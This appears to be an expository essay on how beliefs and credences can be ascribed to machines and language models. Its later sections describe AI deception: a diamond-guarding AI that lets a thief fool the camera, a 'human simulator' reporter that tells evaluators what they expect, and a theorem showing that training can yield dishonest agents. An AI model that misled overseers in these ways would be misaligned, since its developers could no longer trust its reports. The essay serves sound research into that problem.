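*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on its persona, and that probes for traits vary in effectiveness as a result. The same may not hold for truth, but if it does, a truth probe trained on the standard assistant would be less reliable when the model adopts another persona. Smolin and Wilder's finding that z predicts decisions in unseen domains is a behavioural counterpart of uniformity, but it doesn't show that one internal representation is responsible for those decisions.

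### Single decisions and longer tasks

Smolin and Wilder restrict their conclusions to single-shot decisions, in which a model receives a description, faces one unknown and answers once. Even in their Werewolf cases, they stop the game at a particular turn and ask about a single player. They leave to future work the question of whether beliefs predict behaviour equally well in other tasks.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' credences changed over games with several rounds with the changes that Bayes' rule required. In early rounds, credences measured from the models' internal states followed the rule considerably better than the credences the models stated, but both followed it less and less closely as the games went on. An observer who inferred a credence in the first round and updated it by Bayes' rule would therefore track the model's beliefs less accurately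 with each round.

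## Where the set of alternatives comes from

In nearly every method so far, somebody had to list the alternatives before anyone could ascribe a credence. Smolin and Wilder decided that a patient either has kidney disease or doesn't, and Richens and colleagues' procedure needs an experimenter to decide that a door is either open or not open. The choice of list matters because it can change the credences themselves, not just how detailed a picture we get of them.

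### Equal weights on different lists

Suppose a machine must predict the colour of a ball drawn from a bag it knows nothing about, and it gives equal credence to every alternative on its list. If the list is "red" and "not red", its credence in red is 1/2. If the list is "red", "blue" and "green", its credence in red is 1/3, although it has learned nothing new about how many balls are red. Brafman and Tennenholtz's averaging rule has the same weakness, because splitting one world into three could change the machine's action.

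The list of three colours may look like the natural one here, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised an example in which no list does. A factory produces cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. What credence should a machine have that the next cube's side is at most 1 cm?

| Quantity the machine treats as uniform | Full range | Range if the side is at most 1 cm | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
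| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three machines have the same information, because a cube has a side of at most 2 cm exactly when its volume is at most 8 cm³. Schwarz says in *Simplicity and indifference* that the tricky part is to explain what makes alternatives similar enough to deserve equal credence.

Credences can depend on the list even when the weights are unequal. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) describes a model of such decision-makers by the economists Ahn and Ergin. Each description of an event has a weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight on the list. Suppose a diagnostic program gives "mechanical fault" and "electrical fault" a weight of 3 each, so each has a probability of 1/2. Someone then replaces "electrical fault" with "flat battery" and "loose wire", which have a weight of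 2 each. The probability of a mechanical fault falls to 3/7, and the combined probability of the two electrical faults is 4/7. A mechanic who tends to overlook loose wires until somebody mentions them might reason similarly.

Data can remove most of this dependence. Suppose the machine with the bag starts as though it had already drawn one ball of each colour on its list. It then draws 100 balls, returning each one before drawing the next, and 60 are red. Its credence in red is now 61/102, or 0.598, with the two-colour list and 61/103, or 0.592, with the three-colour list. Next-token probabilities for common words also depend little on the list of alternatives, because developers fit them to a vast amount of text.

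The same is true of much longer lists. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every sequence of observations a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run it, but *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that it predicts as well as any computable predictor, to within a constant amount of error. The constant comes from the starting weights. A predictor that gives the right hypothesis a starting weight of 1/1,024 can fall behind it by at most 10 bits of logarithmic score in total, however long the sequence, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

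However, data determine only the credences they are relevant to. If the machine's camera can't distinguish blue from green, its draws don't help it divide the remaining 0.4 between them. If it splits the 0.4 equally, its credence in blue will be about 0.2, or about 0.13 if its list also includes yellow, which the camera can't distinguish from them either. More draws won't reduce this difference. The choice of list therefore matters most for machines in unfamiliar situations, and for questions that a machine's inputs can't settle.

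### Small worlds

The states in Savage's theorem are also a list that someone has to choose, and any such list is a coarse version of a longer one. Savage called a decision problem with a manageable list a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts how he used two proverbs to explain that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but can't cross some bridges in a large world until you come to them. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage said it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

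Even in a small world, the theorem can assign the wrong probabilities, because what counts there as an outcome may be another uncertain situation in a larger world. The second delivery robot, which had a credence of 1/4 in cloud but bet as if the figure were 1/2, was an example. A larger world can show why charge was worth three times as much to it on a cloudy day. Suppose an extra unit of charge is useful only if the robot would otherwise run out before its last delivery, which has a probability of 0.6 on a cloudy day and 0.2 on a sunny one:

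| Weather | Would run out | Wouldn't run out | Total credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Sunny | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Extra charge matters only in the "would run out" column, where cloud and sun are equally likely. The robot is therefore indifferent between getting the charge if it is cloudy and getting it if it is sunny.

An observer who has listed only the weather cannot tell from the robot's bets that the list leaves out something relevant. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage thought this was unlikely to mislead anyone, but admitted he had no practical test to rule it out. Moving to a larger world helps only if that world is large enough, because the value of making the last delivery may depend on something the observer has left out, such as whether the customer is at home.

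### What a frog's detector represents

So far, the observer has at least known what the items on his list mean to the machine. When he reads a belief from an internal state, he also has to find out which list the state belongs to. Philosophers often discuss this problem using a frog that snaps its tongue at passing flies, and also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. A state in the frog's brain triggers the snap. That state could represent "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and each reading gives a different verdict on when the frog is right:

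| In front of the frog | The frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live fly | Snaps | Right | Right | Right |
| Edible beetle | Snaps | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Pellet | Snaps | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Dead fly, lying still | Doesn't snap | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The frog's behaviour is the same on all three readings, so behaviour can't show which is correct. Correlation favours "small dark moving thing", but only because the frog is never wrong on that reading, so choosing by correlation leaves as little room for false beliefs as Rosenschein's definition did.

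Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains it with a brain state that seeing a dog usually causes. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, why does the state represent a dog rather than a dog-or-horse? The state also correlates with every link in the causal chain between the dog and the brain, including the pattern of reflected light and the image on the retina.

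The most popular answer, teleosemantics, relies on biological function. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces this approach to work by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. Fred Dretske, who had started from correlation, later added function to his account. A part's function is whatever it does that explains why natural selection preserved it. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. Frogs with the fly detector left more offspring because it helped them get food, and pellets played no part in that. So the detector's function is to indicate food, or perhaps flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

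*Darwin and Disjunction* (Shapiro 2022) disputes Fodor's remark that "piling on the teleology just doesn't help". Fodor argued that in the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and flies were food. A frog that caught one caught the others, so natural selection did not favor frogs that targeted one over frogs that targeted another.

Defenders commonly reply with the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection of and selection for, though *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that some of them misapply it. If a sieve lets through only small balls, which all happen to be green, it selects green balls but selects them for their size. Similarly, frogs reproduced because their prey nourished them, whatever its species, which favours "food" as the content. But small dark moving things set off the detector,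 and Karen Neander's theory, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes, ties content to features of the environment that reliably produce the state. Theorists who agree that function makes error possible therefore still disagree about what the frog represents.

### Function in a trained machine

Training is the machine counterpart of evolution. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* proposes that a network's weights have the function of doing whatever reduced its errors during training. Suppose engineers train a machine to pick stones off a conveyor belt of potatoes, and every stone in the training examples is grey and every potato brown. "Stone" and "grey thing" match the training examples equally well. The engineers can put a grey potato on the belt, a kind of test that a biologist can't run on ancient ponds. If the machine removes the potato, they learn that greyness triggers its arm. But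 like the experimenter with the pellet, they still can't tell whether the machine wrongly took the potato for a stone or rightly took it for something grey.

For language models, where the alternatives come from may depend on the stage of training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pretraining selects for probable text, regardless of whether it is false. Later training tends to penalise replies for being false or incoherent. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also look to this later training for functions that involve the world beyond the text.

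This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. When people rate a model's replies, they reward what seems true to them. As long as the raters are right, the true replies and the convincing ones are the same, just as food and small dark moving things are the same in the pond.

Explaining content by history has another problem. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. This Swampman behaves just like the original, but none of his states has a function, because nothing selected them. Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, in which learning and feedback can also create functions. Swampman would then have no settled content at first but would acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, the copy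 would respond to every input as the trained model does, but on a historical account only the trained model would begin with beliefs. That is awkward for anyone who, like McCarthy, ascribes beliefs to predict behaviour.

Perhaps the world supplies the right list of alternatives, and capable machines converge on it. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They measured which inputs produced similar activations in each network, then compared these similarities between networks. The similarities matched more closely as models became larger and better, even between text models and image models. They suggested that the models were converging on a shared representation of a single underlying reality.

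Landau and Keren object that the measure compares patterns of similarity and doesn't determine what any state is about. Two frogs could agree perfectly about which passing objects are alike, but their agreement wouldn't settle whether they represent flies or food. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental agreement. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, although similarities at a more local level remained.

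### Belief relative to a question

Some philosophers reject the search for one correct list of alternatives. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, and Daniel Hoek treat belief as a relation between an agent, a question and an answer, where the question is a partition. An agent can then believe something under one partition and not under another.

Suppose a directory program lists telephone numbers alphabetically by name. Asked for Ann Reed's number, it answers 5550123. Asked whose number 5550123 is, it reports no result, because it can search only by name. If its belief were a set of possible worlds, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's models, this would be puzzling, because every world in which Ann's number is 5550123 is also one in which 5550123 belongs to Ann. On the question-relative account, the program believes that Ann's number is 5550123 as an answer to "What is Ann's number?"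 but not as an answer to "Whose number is 5550123?"

The account also explains how calculation can change what a machine does. The directory program could sort its entries by number and then answer the second question, without receiving any new information about Ann. If belief were just a set of worlds, a machine would already act on everything that followed from its beliefs, so calculating would make no difference.

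What an agent thinks may depend on the question, even when its credences stay the same. The philosopher Ben Holguín defends the view that to think something is, roughly, to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. The language model in the earlier example gave 0.45 to the sister being a doctor, 0.30 to a lawyer and 0.25 to a teacher. Its best guess is that she is a doctor if the question is "What is her job?", but that she isn't if the question is "Is she a doctor?", because "no" has a credence of 0.55. On this view, what the model thinks is defined only relative to a question.

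Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted a model's behaviour across sixteen prompts, but all sixteen divided the possibilities the same way, into patients with and without kidney disease. The question-relative account also predicts that result. An observer could test whether the belief carries over to another partition by using the same number to predict the model's answer when it has to say which of six conditions best explains the patient's tiredness.

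If the prediction failed, the observer could say that the model was inconsistent or that it had different beliefs relative to different questions. But an observer who treated every prompt as a new question could explain away any inconsistency, and his ascriptions would no longer predict anything. A reasonable limit is to treat prompts as different questions only when they partition the possibilities differently. A bet on kidney disease and an instruction to screen for it concern the same two alternatives, so they should count as the same question.

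Beliefs relative to different questions must also be connected in some way. Hoek describes a belief state as a web of questions and answers. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, argue that the question-relative account still attributes too much knowledge to agents. The directory program shows how this can happen. It stores everyone's number, so it seems to have the answer to the larger question "Who has which number?", and that answer settles whose number 5550123 is. Either the program has no belief about the larger question, although it stores all the entries, or it has the belief about 5550123 that it appeared to lack.

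Kipper and colleagues think that belief also depends on circumstances and algorithms. A program that could search ten thousand entries for the number might count as believing that the number is Ann's when it has a minute to reply, but not when it has a millisecond. In *Idle Questions* (2024), they add that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly.

### Alternatives missing from the list

An agent may also be unable to consider a question at all. In a standard example, William III of England believed in 1700 that he could avoid a war with France. In every world compatible with this belief, he also avoids a nuclear war with France. Yet it would be odd to say that he believed he could avoid a nuclear war, or to ascribe to him a credence of zero in one. Nuclear war wasn't among the alternatives he could consider, so he had no credence in it.

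A machine with a credence of zero in rain would show it by giving away a ticket that pays out only if it rains. If rain isn't on the machine's list of alternatives, nobody can describe the ticket to it. However, an observer who sees only the machine's ordinary actions may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because the machine ignores rain in both.

The economists Karni and Vierø made the distinction precise by building the list of states from a list of acts and a list of outcomes. A state specifies one outcome for every act, so two acts and two outcomes give 2² = 4 states. If the decision-maker discovers a third outcome, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If it discovers a third act instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, and each old state splits in two. A state is null if changing what happens in it never affects the decision-maker's preferences, which corresponds to a credence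 of zero.

Karni and Vierø illustrate a new outcome with Columbus. Before he sailed, he could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not discovering a continent unknown to him. They illustrate a null state with French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. Karni and Vierø treat the link between the bowls and the fever as conceivable, but not something the doctors believed possible.

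A language model has no such gap at the level of text, since it normally gives every possible string a probability above zero. *Shades of Zero* (2025) found that differences among very small probabilities carry information. It compared phrases describing probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, drying your hair with a dragon's breath is impossible, and drying it with the number seven is inconceivable because it makes no sense. For every model tested, average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) rose from each category to the next. Counting word sequences in a large body of text didn't reproduce these differences.

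A credence in a string isn't necessarily a credence in what the string describes. A language model trained only on texts from before 1700 would give some tiny probability to the words "nuclear war", but this wouldn't mean that it had considered a nuclear war.

A machine can learn from surprises and still not allow for the possibility that its set of alternatives is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents that explore to find out which causal model of their environment is correct. Such an agent is always certain that the correct model is among those it currently considers, even if observations have repeatedly forced it to abandon its earlier beliefs. To give any weight to the possibility of an unknown model, it would first have to represent that possibility.

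### Keeping the old ratios

When a new alternative appears, Bayes' rule can't give it a credence, because the rule only redistributes credence among alternatives already on the list. Karni and Vierø propose "reverse Bayesianism", under which the new alternative takes credence from the old ones in proportion. If s and t are old states with credences above zero, then

new credence in s / new credence in t = old credence in s / old credence in t.

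Suppose a printer has stopped, and a repair program gives a paper jam a credence of 0.6 and an empty tray 0.4. The program then learns that printers can overheat. If it gives overheating a credence of 0.2, the other two must fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø derive this constant ratio from conditions on choices. The main condition is that learning about overheating doesn't change the program's preference between two actions that have the same result whenever the printer has overheated. Its preferences between risks with known odds must also stay the same.

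They apply the same rule to the yellow fever case, in which a null state gains credence, and to cases in which an old state splits. The machine with the bag violates the rule for splits. If "not red" divides into "blue" and "green", the two must share the old 1/2, and red stays at 1/2. Giving each colour 1/3 would change the ratio of red to not red from 1:1 to 1:2.

The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 for overheating. Karni and Vierø concede this but argue that ordinary Bayesianism has the same limitation, because it doesn't supply a machine's starting credences. The comparison is fair, but someone who knows all the program's credences before the discovery still can't predict what credence it will give overheating afterward.

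The rule also requires somebody to decide which new states correspond to the old ones. Suppose overheating always jams the paper. The states without overheating keep their ratio of 0.48 to 0.32, but the program's credence that the paper is jammed is now 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, more than twice its credence that the tray is empty. An observer who matched old states to new ones by their descriptions would see the ratio change and think the program had broken the rule.

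Sometimes the discovery is also evidence about the old alternatives. If the program learns about overheating from a technician who is refilling the paper tray, it should also raise its credence that the tray was empty. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule to such cases by adding a step of ordinary conditioning. The agent drops the states that the discovery rules out and keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the rest. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery rules out none of the old states.

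Karni and Vierø (2016) later allowed for agents that expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. The repair program could give 0.54 to a jam, 0.36 to an empty tray and 0.10 to "something else". If it then discovered that overheating was a possibility, it could move credence to overheating from "something else" and leave the other two values unchanged. But the agent also has to assign a value to outcomes it can't describe, and the observer still can't tell which discoveries "something else" covers.

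### Pricing every sentence

Logical induction goes further by starting with all the sentences of a formal language, so nobody has to choose a partition. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it for uncertainty about mathematics. For example, if the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 is true, it follows from any other truth, including 1 + 1 = 2. Ordinary probability theory then requires at least as much credence in the claim as in 1 + 1 = 2, so it doesn't allow even a reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit to be uncertain.

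In logical induction, the reasoner's credences are prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of proven theorems each day. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This criterion is weaker than de Finetti's, which in effect requires a reasoner to be safe even from a bookmaker who knows more mathematics.

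The traders don't need anyone to settle every bet. Suppose a share in a sentence costs 50 cents and a share in its negation costs 30 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is worth a dollar whichever sentence is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market can therefore give sensible prices even to sentences that nobody can prove or refute. The bet on whether the galaxy has an even number of stars failed because nobody would pay out, but here the logical relations between sentences partly replace payouts.

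Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, and prove that its prices become logically consistent in the limit. When a digit of π is too hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give the claim that it is a 7 a credence of about 0.1. It can also learn which sentences are mutually exclusive, and to that extent it finds partitions without being given them. For example, a program run on the input 7 can't output both 0 and 1, and the algorithm can learn to keep the total price of those two claims at or below 1 before running the program.

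On any day, the algorithm has listed prices for only finitely many sentences, and every other sentence gets a price of zero by default. The default does no lasting harm because, unlike a credence of zero under Bayes' rule, a price of zero can later rise. But on a particular day, a price of zero can reflect either disbelief or unawareness, and an observer has to check the list to tell which.

The guarantees hold eventually, but the bounds on how long that takes are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. They also fix the language in advance, which matters more for belief ascription. A market whose language can describe jams and paper trays but not heat will never assign a probability to a sentence about overheating. The criterion also doesn't determine what the words refer to. Something must connect the sentence "the paper is jammed" to printers for it to be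 about paper, and the market would give it the same probability if it meant only that a warning light was on.

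## Beliefs about things that cannot be observed

A printer's user can see its warning light but may have to infer that the paper has jammed. People often want to ask a machine about latent variables like the jam, and when they can't check the answer, they depend on the machine to report what it believes.

Researchers often draw a causal influence diagram to show who can observe what. The diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe what an agent does, and utility variables describe what it is trained to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes that variable's value when it decides. Every variable except the decisions has specified probabilities for its values, given the variables that point to it, and the agent's policy supplies the probabilities for its decisions.

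Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports:

| Variable | Kind | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | Chance | Nothing |
| Measured temperature, rainfall and wind | Chance | Sunshine |
| Question | Chance | Nothing |
| Answer | Decision | Question, measurements |
| Utility | Utility | Question, measurements, answer |

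The measurements are observable to the weather reporter because they have arrows to its answer. Sunshine is latent, though the reporter may be able to infer it from its effects on the measurements. If the question is about a measurement, the utility is 1 for the correct value and 0 for any other.

### Belief as acting on an observation

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used diagrams of this kind to define belief by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates this definition, under which an agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false.

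They apply it to a war game with two players. The first player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is, and either defends its position or retreats. The opponent sees this move and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

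In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. An opponent that sees the signaller defend expects 0.9 points from leaving it alone and 0.1 from attacking.

Suppose a weak signaller defends and the opponent leaves it alone. The opponent would have done the same if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The definition doesn't supply a credence, because the opponent would make the same choice with any credence above 1/2.

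The signaller is a harder case because it has observed its own type but defends whether it is strong or weak. Observing the opposite type wouldn't change its move, so the definition ascribes to it no belief about whether it is weak or strong. A weak signaller that knows it is bluffing therefore gets the same description as one that never found out its type.

We can tell a signaller that knows it is weak from one that doesn't know its type by changing the game so that the opponent can't attack. The first will then retreat, while the second will still defend, because it is probably strong. But we are then judging a belief by decisions other than the one the machine faces, and someone has to choose which other decisions count. We still can't detect a belief that affects none of them.

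Latent variables raise a further difficulty, because the definition depends on what the machine would do if it observed p. In a diagram, we can represent this observation by adding an arrow from p to the decision. Friedl and colleagues describe the discovery of Neptune this way: astronomers had inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and when Johann Galle saw it through his telescope in 1846, this added an arrow from Neptune to his decisions. It is less clear what the extra arrow would mean for a trained network, because a weather reporter that has never had a sunshine sensor has no learned response to one.

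### What feedback can reward

Training a machine to say what it believes could avoid the definition's problems, but developers can base their feedback only on what they can observe. If they don't measure sunshine, the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the utility, and they can't directly reward correct answers about it. Bets and scoring rules have the same limit, because somebody has to find out which alternative is true.

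*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem of training a machine to report what it knows about things that the people asking cannot observe directly. The machine may or may not observe them directly itself. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its camera and laser-scanner data to a human. Both have the same data, but only the drone can interpret the laser scans well enough to infer the shapes of nearby objects.

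Christiano and colleagues' main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. It might find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing it in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

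Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases too complicated for people to follow. They describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts into human terms where the predictor places the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. As long as people label every training case correctly, the two give the same answers in training and get the same score. If the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

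### True answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world, given what it has observed. An honest answer may therefore have a credence below a half. The language model whose most probable answer was "doctor", at 0.45, would be honest in giving that answer. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone who asks for a credence needs a different definition of honesty.

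They use two football referees to show that someone can be honest without being truthful. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has perfect linesmen but believes they have been bribed, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest but not truthful, because his model of the world is wrong.

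Friedl and colleagues impose two conditions to make honest and truthful answers coincide. First, whatever the agent observes must settle the question, giving one answer a probability of 1 in the true model of the environment. Second, the agent must perform close enough to optimally under every relevant change to its environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem then implies that the agent's own model is close to the true one. When the errors in its credences are below 1/2, it gives the true answer a higher credence than any other, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

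This result has the same limits as Richens and Everitt's theorem. It holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the agent's answer affects only its utility. The first condition is also demanding. The weather reporter doesn't meet it if a sunny day and a cloudy day can produce the same temperature, rainfall and wind.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when neither condition holds. Suppose an infallible video review checks the suspicious referee's calls, and he is paid for each correct one. He expects to earn most by reporting his best guess, although he will often be wrong. But the developers have no infallible way to check answers about latent variables.

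### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved that good feedback during training can't guarantee an honest agent. In their model, a training strategy consists of a learning algorithm, a way of collecting data, and an objective that depends only on what the developers observe. The developers can train the agent in some versions of the environment but not all. An agent is robustly capable in a set of versions if it follows an optimal policy in each. For example, a robustly capable weather reporter that is rewarded for reporting the actual wind correctly will stop relying on a wind gauge that has jammed.

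The theorem makes these assumptions:

- An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training versions of the environment, but makes some in at least one other version.
- The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. This means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that acts optimally in the training versions.

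Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that says whatever the evaluator would judge to be true. (This is Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, except that the evaluator needn't be human.) The proof goes as follows:

1. Consider two goals an agent might have. One is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the other is to match the evaluator's judgement.
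2. In the training versions, the evaluator is always right, so the same policies are optimal for both goals.
3. In some other version, the evaluator makes a mistake, and the two goals require different answers.
4. Take an agent that matches the evaluator optimally in every version. By step 2, it is also an optimal truth-teller throughout training.
5. A strategy that may produce any agent that is optimal in training may therefore produce this one, which gives dishonest answers in the version from step 3.

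Suppose the weather reporter's evaluators can't observe sunshine, so they call every dry day sunny. All the training reports come from inland weather stations, where dry days really are always sunny. The reporter has learned elsewhere that dry, windless days at a certain coastal station are foggy:

| Weather report | Is it sunny? | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, dry | Yes | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
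| Inland, rain | No | "Not sunny" | "Not sunny" |
| Coast, dry, no wind | No | "Not sunny" | "Sunny" |

No amount of inland data distinguishes the two reporters. Adding the foggy days to the training data makes the problem worse if the evaluators still label them sunny. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because honest answers then score lower. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

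The impossibility theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely, and it relies mainly on the assumption of indifference. Real learning algorithms have tendencies of their own, and one of these might be to favour honest reporters. If developers had good reason to believe this, their strategy wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. But they can't get that reason from the agent's answers in training, because honest and dishonest agents would give the same answers.

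### Using the machine's internals

Developers can also look at how a reporter computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that might make training favour the direct translator, but found a possible counterexample to each.

A penalty for complexity could favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a rule for converting the predictor's variables into human ones. But the more the predictor's model differs from ours, the more complicated this rule becomes. If the predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in it could be longer than a model of human reasoning.

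A penalty for computation time might work better, because the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But this advantage could disappear if the training questions were easy enough for the human simulator to answer quickly.

Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on what the predictor computes last. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which comes at the end, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. After the rigging, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before the predictor has computed whether the thief takes it, so the penalty favors the dishonest answer.

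Experiments with truth probes give some reason for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that probes could usually still recover the correct answer from a model's activations. But access to internals isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues' reporter has access to the predictor's internal computations, and it can still learn to simulate people because people supply its labels. A probe trained on statements that people can check could have the same fault.

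### When the machine's variables aren't ours

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share a language. Every variable has a unique name, a question is one of these names, and an answer is one of the named variable's possible values. The true model of the environment and the agent's own model contain the same variables. The developers and the agent may disagree about whether it is sunny, but both have a variable for sunshine with the values "sunny" and "not sunny".

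Without this assumption, the definition of honesty can fail. An honest answer is the value with the highest probability in the agent's model, so if the model has no variable for sunshine, no answer is honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to future work.

Some mismatches are easy to fix because the predictor's model contains everything needed to answer a person's question, only in finer detail. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, people have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, which records what is there. A reporter can find the point that contains the diamond and check whether that point is in the vault, in a robber's pack, and so on.

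But a machine might also predict the course of a society from large-scale patterns that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. Christiano and colleagues think that such a model would still allow predictions about individuals, but they see a risk that training would produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the machine's variables are neither finer nor coarser than ours and we might not recognise them as concepts.

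### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell looked for conditions under which a translation must exist. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second's, whatever the second's is. For belief ascription, the first agent would be a person and the second a machine.

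They call a latent variable L natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given L, the two parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L). Everything the two parts have in common is due to L.
- **Redundancy.** Each part determines L by itself, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose two cameras photograph the same traffic light at the same moment, against unrelated backgrounds. The light's colour is natural over the photos, because either photo shows it and the photos have nothing else in common. Now suppose a machine has no variable for colour and explains the photos by which lamp is lit (top, middle or bottom) and whether that lamp is warm or cold. Each of the six combinations determines the colour, so "top, warm" and "top, cold" both mean red. If the machine has a credence of 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second, an observer can ascribe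 to it a credence of 0.7 in red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this always works if the person's variable is natural and the machine's variable meets the mediation condition. Suppose some value of the machine's variable were compatible with both red and green. The photos are independent given that value, so one could show red and the other green. But this never happens, because both photos show the same light. Each value of the machine's variable is therefore compatible with only one colour.

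They also prove that no other variable has this guarantee. A machine could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its latent variable, since either trivially meets the mediation condition. If a person's variable is a function of every latent variable the machine might use, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

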